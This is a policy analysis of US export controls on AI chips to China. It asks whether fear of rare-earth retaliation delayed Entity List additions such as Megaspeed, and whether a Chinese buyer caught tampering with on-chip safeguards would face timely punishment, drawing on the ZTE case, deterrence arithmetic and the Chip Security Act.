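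Self-deterrence is therefore more likely than not for the approved entries. The argument is weaker for the shelved measures on routers and data center equipment, because the office responsible had lost about half its staff and TP-Link was offering ways to meet the department's concerns.

If the anonymous accounts are right, the fear in the Megaspeed case was mainly Lutnick's. He reportedly warned of a trade war, while the President and most of the senior officials involved favored acting. That makes "self-deterrence" an odd term for what the government did, but the effect for Megaspeed was the same because Commerce controlled publication. The main alternative explanation is Nvidia's influence over the department, which House Democrats are investigating and no public evidence rules out. Lutnick's reported words make fear the more likely explanation, but they come from anonymous sources who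 wanted him to lose the argument.

### Evidence against a general fear of acting

In March 2025 BIS added about 80 organizations to the Entity List at once. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six subsidiaries of Inspur, which Tom's Hardware calls China's largest server maker. Lutnick said the United States would not let adversaries use American technology "to bolster their own militaries", and Beijing promised "necessary measures" in reply, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*.

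Officials had reason to know what those measures might be. In February, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that China would probably restrict more minerals, including rare earths, and that each round would likely do more damage than the last. When an interviewer asked Greer a year later whether the administration had anticipated the rare earth embargo, he answered, "we've always known they have that leverage", according to Semafor's *Greer* (2026). So the administration knew about the danger in March and went ahead, though it had not yet experienced a magnet shortage.

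September 2025 is the better counterexample because it came after the spring shortage. BIS listed 23 organizations in China the same month that negotiators met in Madrid, and then issued the Affiliates Rule. The shortage evidently had not made officials too afraid to act.

The dates are more informative than the totals. BIS made its last additions before the thirteen-month gap on October 8, 2025, and China announced its sweeping rare earth controls the next day. This timing fits a fear that took hold after October 9 much better than one that shaped policy throughout 2025. But even a fear that began then doesn't explain why BIS also stopped listing companies in Turkey and the Emirates.

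Officials defending their record often cite Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell a weakened Blackwell in China, Gordon reports. The administration later refused to allow the B30A, the weakened version Nvidia had planned for Chinese customers, and kept the ban on stronger versions. Those refusals are good evidence that Nvidia could not get everything it asked for, and that the administration would not approve the sale of just any chip to keep the talks friendly.

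They are poor evidence about fear of retaliation. Officials could refuse the B30A by leaving an existing control in place, and Beijing seems to mind old controls less than new ones. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow who studies Chinese technology, told The Korea Times that Beijing had probably grown more comfortable with the existing restrictions as its own chip industry advanced. Triolo expected strong retaliation for any new restrictions. An administration that feared retaliation could therefore refuse the B30A at little risk and still keep DeepSeek off the Entity List.

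Much the same is true of Greer's statement in September 2026 that Washington had taken national security controls "off the table". He had been consistent about this for months. In April he answered "No" when Semafor asked whether export controls would be up for discussion in Beijing. After the May summit he said the leaders had not discussed chip controls. In September he also called the best American chips "crown jewels" that were not really part of the negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*.

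Greer's statements deserve some weight, but Bessent had also denied in June 2025 that chips were part of a bargain, and a month later he called the H20 control a negotiating chip. The truce extension that Bessent announced the day before Greer spoke also led BIS to prolong its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, a rule BIS had justified on national security grounds. Greer may have had only chips in mind. Even if a control is not up for negotiation, the department in charge can quietly decline to add to it. Listings for more than 100 companies were reportedly pending in June, and BIS had still published none of them when Greer spoke.

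The news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) more directly challenges the idea that the administration was fearful. It says Trump "often unleashes punitive technology threats or action" before he meets Xi. The Affiliates Rule and the 100 percent tariff threat both came in the weeks before the South Korea meeting, and the data center rule came three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. However, threats are easy to make, and Trump never carried out the tariff threat. Fortune (2025) reports that he soon acknowledged that tariffs at that level were not sustainable. That is close to a public admission that the cost to the United States limited what he was willing to do, though it concerned tariffs, not export controls.

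### What analysts make of the record

Several former officials and China specialists think China's control of rare earths now restrains Washington. Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator, said it "ties the president's hands". Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, told Chen and Potkin in *China Curbs on Rare Earths for US Weapons Weaken Trump's Tariff Hand* that it had taken Trump's team "a few punches in the nose" to see that it could no longer get a lopsided trade deal. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters in June 2026 that the lack of new blacklist entries showed trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

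The best argument for this view is that the pressure has continued. Defense One (2025) describes China's licensing system as an effort to build deterrence into trade, since officials can slow shipments without announcing a ban. RSIS's *China’s Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing can adjust the flow to manage tensions without an irreversible cutoff. A small squeeze does China less harm than a full embargo, so American officials have more reason to expect one. In May 2026 Greer gave Beijing a passing grade on rare earth licenses but admitted that they were sometimes slow. By July he was telling senators that the United States was not getting enough critical minerals from China (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*).

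One reply is that China's rare earth leverage will not last. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, counts more than $3.7 billion in government commitments to new supply in the United States, Australia, Canada and Brazil. It expects the West to have meaningful alternatives across the whole supply chain by late 2027, although China would still do most of the processing. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, likewise argues that American chip controls will outlast this leverage. If they are right, holding back until then could be sensible. But Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared blacklisting to whack-a-mole, in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles", and thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

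Kurland also infers more from the gap than it can support. The bureau had lost a fifth of its staff and was listing nobody in any country, so the gap may have had other causes. His conclusion is much stronger for the approved entries than for the gap as a whole.

Others see the easing as ordinary bargaining. The analysts who spoke to Gordon in August 2025 regarded the Nvidia deal as a one-off product of the trade talks. Matt Pearl, Luck's colleague, noted that earlier administrations had also softened their actions during negotiations. On this view, the truce was symmetrical. Caixin's *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains* (2025) describes each government suspending its newest restrictions for a year. The main American controls of 2022 survived, and a frightened government would presumably have given up more.

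The terms look less equal on closer inspection. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that China's suspension was not a concession, since Beijing kept its leverage and gained time to deal with its own weaknesses. FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, agrees that Beijing kept its strongest means of pressure. The United States also kept its main ones. The blacklist is harder to explain as bargaining. A negotiator who holds back a penalty normally tells the other side, to get something in return, but the committee's approvals stayed secret until sources revealed them in June 2026. Washington may have told Beijing about them privately, though nobody has reported that.

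The one-off theory also looks weaker now, because four months after Gordon's article Trump allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, had told Gordon that resistance from Congress, the press and the bureaucracy would probably discourage any further weakening. He was wrong about the H200, though he may have been right about Blackwell. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, blamed "political whim and personalist politics" for what Washington banned or permitted. Her account fits the H200 and Trump's three approvals of a crackdown that never happened. It fits the blacklist less well, because that case lasted thirteen months, longer than a whim usually does.

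People who defend the sales on their merits deny that Washington gave anything up. They usually argue that American chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. An opinion article in Gulf Times extends this argument to rare earths. It argues that China has a strong incentive to keep exporting the minerals as long as it needs American chips, AI models and access to the dollar system, and that the United States would lose this leverage by blacklisting China's leading companies and cutting off technology. An official who believed this could ease a control without fear, because they would expect the sales to make the United States safer from retaliation.

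But dependence gives Washington leverage only if Beijing believes that Washington would cut off the supply, and an administration that avoids adding even one company to the Entity List gives Beijing little reason to believe that. China has also declined to become more dependent, by capping purchases of the H200 and promoting its own chips. And because the argument is about sales, it doesn't justify leaving a company off the list after the committee has found that the company threatens American security. Kessler came closest to offering a justification in July 2026, when he told Congress that enforcing the existing list was important, but he could have done that and still published new entries.

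Some observers of Beijing suggest another reading, that the administration is divided and Trump is China's best protection. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that officials in Beijing thought divisions within the administration were driving the latest curbs and so had good reason to preserve their relationship with Trump. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, also said that American agencies had "different practices", according to The Straits Times. If Beijing sees it that way, US officials can learn less than they might hope from its mild response in November 2026. China may have held back because it regarded the new measures as the work of Trump's subordinates, and it might react differently to a campaign led by Trump himself.

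### How far to trust the evidence

Self-deterrence looks most convincing in the two cases where nearly all the evidence on motive is anonymous. This may be because officials can act on fear more easily in private, since they have to explain withdrawing a published control but not a blacklist entry that never appeared. The pattern could also come from the reporting. Officials give respectable reasons for their public decisions, while the reason for a secret one usually comes from someone who lost the argument and would naturally say "they were afraid of China". More reports of the same kind would not settle the question, but a memorandum by Kessler or Lutnick might.

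The Megaspeed accounts need particular care because officials were blaming each other while some of Trump's advisers discussed Lutnick's future. Bessent's complaint was on the record, but it wasn't wholly reliable. In the same interview, he said Trump had "made it very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips above the A100, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay in blacklisting*. Trump had approved sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, eleven months earlier. Bessent also said that the government had "all the authorities that we need" and only had to use them, according to The Straits Times. That supports the claim that the administration could act, but it also blamed the department that administered those powers. The White House had declared "complete confidence" in Lutnick the day before.

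Nobody outside the government knows how many measures officials considered. The known cases may exaggerate how often fear prevailed, because reporters hear about a hold when somebody is angry enough to talk, while a measure published despite strong fears would look from outside like any other rule. The known cases may also understate it, because staff who expect a refusal stop writing proposals, which leaves no draft to leak or vote to record. It is therefore impossible to say what share of possible actions fear prevented, even if the reports about each known case are accurate.

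The record also covers only one administration. Xi constantly complained to Biden's officials about the chip controls, and in May 2024 Chinese negotiators tied progress on AI safety to loosening them, according to former officials cited by The Korea Times. The Biden administration kept adding controls. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule only a month after China retaliated by banning mineral exports to the United States, so an American government can evidently act after real retaliation.

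That comparison somewhat favors Biden's team, which was about to leave office, would not have to deal with the consequences, and never faced a magnet shortage that stopped car factories. A different president in 2025 might have been just as cautious. Congress could also take some of the decisions away from the president. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators are considering proposals on license reviews and chip tracking, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signaling they would push for strict enforcement when the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Even if a law required a license, Commerce would still decide when to propose a company for the blacklist and when to publish the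 entry.

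## Would a buyer caught tampering with chips be punished?

A large Chinese company caught tampering with licensed chips in 2025 or 2026 could reasonably have expected to keep buying American technology for a year or more. Its punishment would have depended on the Commerce Department, which left approved blacklist entries unpublished and took until November 2026 to list Megaspeed. No such case has come to light, partly because the United States does not yet require safeguards built into the chips it licenses. Tampering also differs in some ways from the conduct officials dealt with in 2025 and 2026, and Congress is close to passing a law on the subject.

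### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst, wrote about the same problem in arms control. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), he observed that the debate of the time heavily stressed how to detect violations, which he thought was not enough. "What counts are the political and military consequences of a violation," he wrote, as quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), because these determine whether the violator ultimately gains. Iklé later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Presidents Nixon and Ford, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011). Four decades after Iklé's article, Brad Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001) still called his question the fundamental one about compliance with arms control.

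In an earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

Restoring the balance after a violation is harder with chips than it was with weapons. A country that discovers a rival's secret arsenal can build up its own, but a buyer caught tampering keeps its chips and loses only future deliveries. Threatening to stop deliveries is therefore a weak deterrent for a company that already has most of what it wants. Blacklisting is a stronger punishment because it also cuts the company off from controlled software, tools and parts unrelated to the license.

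### From an alert to a penalty

Officials must complete five steps between a tamper alert and a lasting penalty. The cases from 2025 and 2026 are mostly relevant to the later steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone confirms that chips are missing or altered | Thin: Megaspeed only |
| Attribution | Officials establish who is responsible | Thin: Megaspeed only |
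| Proposal | An agency asks for a penalty | Good: a committee approved DeepSeek, CXMT and others for the blacklist |
| Political decision | Commerce revokes the license or publishes the blacklist entry | Good: the unpublished entries and the Megaspeed delay |
| Survival | The penalty outlasts the next round of talks | Indirect: the H20 restriction, the software letters and the Affiliates Rule |

A chip that stops reporting may simply have failed, or its data center may have lost a connection. If one chip in a thousand stopped reporting each month for harmless reasons, the 879,000 chips that Commerce had approved for China by May 2026 would produce about 880 false alarms a month. BIS could not treat every one as an offense, so someone would have to inspect the chips in person.

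American inspectors cannot visit a site in China without the Chinese Commerce Ministry's cooperation. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to that company more cumbersome. After another 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding it to the Entity List. But BIS added no company in China to the Entity List for over a year, so a buyer might doubt that officials would keep to this schedule.

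Even a completed inspection may not settle much, as the continuing dispute over Megaspeed's chips shows. A working safeguard could have shown which of those chips were still in Malaysia and when any others stopped reporting.

The company named in the license may blame tampering on a tenant, a repair contractor or a thief. Officials can avoid part of this argument by requiring the buyer to account for its chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes location reports as a way for owners to provide evidence that they have not diverted their chips. If a license requires such evidence by a deadline, BIS only has to prove that the buyer missed the deadline, not who opened the machine.

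The proposal step seems to have worked in 2025, when the interagency committee voted to add companies to the list. Commerce then left those companies off the published list, and BIS has lost staff, so the step may work less well now.

The record on the political decision to punish is the most discouraging, but it mainly concerns the Entity List. Commerce could also revoke a license, which needs no committee vote or public notice, so revocations may have happened without outsiders hearing of them. Kessler or Lutnick might find a quiet revocation easier to accept, since Beijing could ignore it without losing face, but a secret penalty does little to deter other buyers.

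Washington lifted the H20 restriction after about three months, the restrictions on chip-design software after less than two months, and the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. None of these measures was a penalty for a particular buyer's conduct. Blacklist entries have lasted longer, probably because removing one takes a unanimous vote.

An older case is a closer match. In 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American technology to Iran and promised to discipline the employees involved. Instead, it paid them bonuses and misled BIS about it. In April 2018, BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years, and ZTE soon had to stop its main operations. Trump announced in May that he and Xi were working to get the company back into business. ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and by July BIS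 had lifted the ban.

The ZTE case shows that BIS can completely cut off a major Chinese company during a trade dispute for breaking a promise. The cutoff lasted about three months, and ZTE paid $1 billion to end it. A buyer studying this case would expect to be able to negotiate its way out of a cutoff, but at a high price.

### How likely must punishment be?

The condition for deterrence, with the same symbols as before, is that punishment must be more likely than

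*q* = *G* / (*p* × *L*).

In an example with invented numbers, tampering is worth 100 to the buyer, the buyer would lose 300 from a full supply cutoff, and the safeguard detects tampering 90 percent of the time. The threat of a cutoff then deters tampering only if the chance of punishment after detection is above 100 / (0.9 × 300), or about 37 percent.

Each of the five steps can fail. If each has an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent. That is too low to deter tampering, even though no single step looks especially weak. Raising the political decision's chance of success from 80 to 95 percent would bring the total to 39 percent, just enough to deter tampering.

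Delay raises the required chance of punishment. Suppose the buyer loses 300 from a cutoff that covers 36 months, after which the buyer expects domestic chips to be good enough. If Washington takes 17 months to act, about as long as the gap between Nvidia's own ban on Megaspeed and the government's listing, only 19 months of the cutoff are left. The loss falls to 300 × 19/36, or about 158, and the required chance rises to about 70 percent.

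| Delay before the cutoff starts | Loss to the buyer | Punishment must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 37% |
| 6 months | 250 | 44% |
| 12 months | 200 | 56% |
| 17 months | 158 | 70% |
| 22 months | 117 | 95% |
| 24 months | 100 | Cannot deter |

Once the delay reaches a little under 23 months, even certain punishment is not enough to deter the buyer. Ending a cutoff early has the same effect as starting it late. With a three-month cutoff like ZTE's, this buyer would lose only 25, not counting any fine.

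The table assumes that American chips will matter only until a fixed date. If Washington imposed a full 36-month penalty no matter when it acted, delay would weaken the punishment less, though a buyer could use the extra time to stockpile. Buyers also don't know these numbers. A cautious company might refuse to risk its whole supply on a guess about politics in Washington, and its managers might care more about being prosecuted themselves than about the company's losses.

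Of the factors that would deter a buyer from tampering, the loss from a cutoff may currently be the weakest. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, so a Chinese company that already owns H200s has no deliveries of them to lose. Beijing's cap on H200 purchases had made the supply less valuable even before that. Washington could increase the buyer's potential loss by approving sales in small batches, each only after the chips in the previous batch had reported in correctly. The buyer could then tamper with only a few chips before putting the rest of its order at risk.

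### What the safeguard proposals would have Washington do

People who design on-chip safeguards have generally been more specific about the technology than about the punishment for tampering. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed an interagency group to coordinate policy and recommended that Commerce use commercial incentives to get chip companies to improve security. It also considered how hostile a chip's owner might be. Evidence of tampering may be enough to restrain an owner who fears being caught, but an owner without that fear calls for much stronger hardware. Washington's reputation for punishing violations therefore partly determines which kind of owner it faces.

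Another proposal relies on rewards. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would have BIS apply tighter restrictions to chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse and lighter ones to chips with security features. The natural penalty for tampering would be to lose the lighter treatment. Returning the buyer to the ordinary rules might be easier to defend to Beijing than a new sanction, but an official would still have to impose the penalty.

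Some chip designs would impose a penalty automatically. RAND researchers have described offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid digital permit that someone has to renew periodically. James Petrie and colleagues, in their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe a secure enclosure that can disable the chip when someone opens it. In 2025 and 2026, Commerce protected DeepSeek from a penalty by doing nothing, but under offline licensing, a chip would stop working if Commerce did nothing about its expiring permit. To spare a company that had broken the rules, an official who feared Beijing's reaction would have to renew its permit.

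That advantage has limits. Officials could routinely renew the permits without asking questions, and they could face the same pressure to renew them before a summit. Beijing would also have good reason to reject chips that a foreign government can switch off.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been more cautious. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. An early text published by the House China Select Committee would have required Commerce to make license holders promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering or attempted tampering. Commerce would have had 180 days to impose this duty.

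The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then offered a version for the annual defense bill, in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. It would work roughly like this:

- Within 210 days of enactment, Commerce reports to Congress on which security mechanisms it plans to propose.
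- Within a year, it requires every covered AI chip sent abroad to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. China is one, as a country under a US arms embargo.
- The mechanism need not be on the chip. Regular audits can qualify, as can declarations by a US company that keeps control of the chips. Another option is location checks, in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server.
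- Within two years, Commerce studies ways to prevent tampering and estimates what it would cost someone to defeat them at scale. It may then require stronger mechanisms.

The tampering clause is weaker and broader than the original. Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to report tampering, so the Secretary could leave it out. If he includes it, companies would have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. Evidence of tampering is only one example of such a failure, so a company would have to report even without proof of wrongdoing.

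Under Huizenga's text, violating the act, or any rule or license issued under it, would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. For 100,000 chips at the H20's price of $12,000 each, the maximum civil fine would be $2.4 billion. But the text does not directly prohibit tampering, so Commerce would need to prohibit it in its rule or in the license. The text also does not set a minimum penalty or a deadline for responding to a report.

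The bill also requires the Secretary to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification before waiving the security requirements, but he does not have to tell Congress if he receives a report of tampering and does nothing. The 2025 and 2026 cases suggest that such inaction is a greater danger than a waiver.

The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which disables a chip, or geofencing, which stops it working outside a permitted area. Omitting them makes the bill easier for industry to accept and probably makes American chips easier to sell, but these designs depend least on a later political decision. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. Location checks and audits clearly can't, because they only give institutions information to act on.

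The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office expected the committee's version to expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties. It made that prediction to estimate government revenue, not how well the bill would deter violations, and a law that everyone obeyed would also produce few penalties. But ten people would be a small staff for monitoring hundreds of thousands of chips if the rule generated many alerts.

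The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. The Senate included it in its version of the defense bill, along with two other chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. In November the Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers on all three but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include them in the final package, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bills had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but they have passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

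One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, could weaken the threat behind this one. It would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. There are strong security arguments for that, but a buyer who can't get the next chip anyway has less to lose by tampering with the one it has.

The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. This would make it harder for officials to forget a case. But the deadline applies only to opening an investigation, which BIS already did for Megaspeed in 2024. Whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, so they would get nothing if the government could not make the violator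 pay.

### Nvidia as the enforcer

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, without waiting for the law. The announcement came three days before Huang testified to the Senate. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

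A seller can cut off a customer without waiting for government officials to agree. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list 17 months before the government acted, and in November 2026 it halted deliveries of advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries within days. If Nvidia committed in its contracts to suspend deliveries when too many of a customer's chips stopped reporting, the customer would face a penalty that Commerce could not delay.

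However, Nvidia loses a sale whenever it punishes a customer. It adopted these measures during a scandal, amid a bipartisan push for investigations of the company (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and it may enforce them less strictly once the attention fades. Megaspeed also reportedly kept buying chips after the ban, possibly through affiliates. A seller's penalty probably works best when the government checks that the seller imposes it.

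### How a buyer could contest the finding

An episode in 2025 suggests how China might respond to an accusation based on data from the chip itself. On July 31, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents but published no technical evidence.

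Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. In a blog post on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected kill switches in principle, arguing that hackers would find and exploit them. The complaint concerned a chip with no known tracking function.

A buyer accused of tampering could use the same complaint as a defense, saying it disabled a foreign surveillance device to protect its customers' data. American critics have already made some of the technical argument. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location verification could make the chips, and the systems that use them, less secure. The buyer could also cite Chinese laws on keeping data inside the country. Huizenga's amendment directs Commerce to be flexible where such laws require it, which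 may help honest buyers but would also give others an excuse.

Open disclosure would weaken this defense. A buyer who signed a contract describing the tracking software could hardly claim to have discovered a secret backdoor. Independent engineers could inspect the software before the sale, and a third party could confirm that chips were missing without relying on data that only the US government can read. None of this would help if the Chinese government ordered its companies to remove the software. Punishing a buyer would then mean confronting the Chinese government, which Commerce reportedly tried to avoid.

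### Prosecutions and fines

American authorities kept enforcing export controls during the talks, even as they eased some of them. On July 28, 2025, the day negotiators met in Stockholm, the Justice Department announced that Cadence would plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for past sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that BIS had blacklisted in 2015. Earlier that month, BIS had lifted its new restriction on Cadence's sales to China as part of the London deal.

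The smuggling prosecutions continued after the truce:

- In November 2025 the Justice Department brought charges over high-tech chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.
- On December 8, the day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the department disclosed guilty pleas by a Houston company and its owner. They had taken part in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s illegally.
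- In March 2026, shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. One was a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

BIS also fined Applied Materials and Bosch in 2026. These cases are hard to square with a general order to avoid upsetting Beijing.

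But the penalties fell mostly on American and European companies and on people whom American police could arrest, and less on the customers in China. None of the Chinese buyers in the smuggling cases can have been added to the Entity List during the long gap in additions. After the Super Micro indictment, Senator Warren and others asked Commerce to suspend all licenses for Nvidia AI chips and servers bound for China and Southeast Asia, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Commerce kept issuing licenses, and by July more Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s.

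Prosecutors can bring a case without the Commerce Secretary's approval, and China has less reason to retaliate over an American executive than over one of its own leading companies. A smuggler also needs people in the United States or a friendly country to obtain the chips, and arresting them makes smuggling riskier even if the customer escapes. A licensed buyer receives its chips legally, so arresting middlemen would not affect it much. Prosecution could still deter outside engineers or server companies from helping it tamper, especially if they do business in the United States.

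Some Chinese buyers are within reach of American law. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and Tencent owns American game companies. The United States could fine these companies and would have some means of collecting. Its willingness to do so would again depend on politics, with more money at stake on both sides.

### Is tampering different from the cases of 2025 and 2026?

The main argument for expecting punishment is that tampering breaks an agreed condition. Licensing a weaker chip is a policy choice, and an administration can change its mind about how dangerous a chip is without excusing misconduct. The easing of the H20 and H200 controls is therefore weak evidence of how officials would treat a company that accepted terms and then broke them. The Affiliates Rule is not a close match either, because it affected thousands of companies that had not been individually accused of anything.

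A penalty for tampering would also give Beijing less to object to. It would affect one company, and US officials could present it as enforcing an existing bargain. Chinese officials reportedly react more strongly to new controls than to old ones. The Megaspeed listing had drawn no public retaliation by the end of November, and revoking a license might provoke even less reaction. If US officials failed to punish a clear case, their approach of selling chips under conditions would look worthless, which would embarrass an administration that has publicly defended it.

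These are good reasons to expect some punishment, but they don't fully rebut the evidence from the blacklist. The dozens of Chinese companies that officials reportedly suspected of selling restricted Nvidia chips were still unlisted in June 2026, and Megaspeed was under suspicion for two years. Both cases involved possible violations rather than policy choices, but that made little difference.

The suspected sellers had not signed a license with the US government, and the proof against them may have been incomplete. A tampering case could be clearer if the license stated the buyer's duty and the safeguard recorded the breach. But clear evidence helps less when officials already agree on the facts and the Secretary is worried about a trade war, as Lutnick reportedly was.

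The buyer's identity would probably matter more than the strength of the evidence. A small data center operator in Malaysia could now expect to lose its supplies fairly quickly, because Nvidia is watching such companies, they need licenses under the November rule, and Beijing has limited reason to defend them. Tencent or Alibaba could expect the US to be much more cautious. Each has many American licenses and the backing of a government that can withhold rare earths, and a breach might come to light weeks before a summit. Companies of that size are also the most able to pay for skilled tampering and to use the extra computing power.
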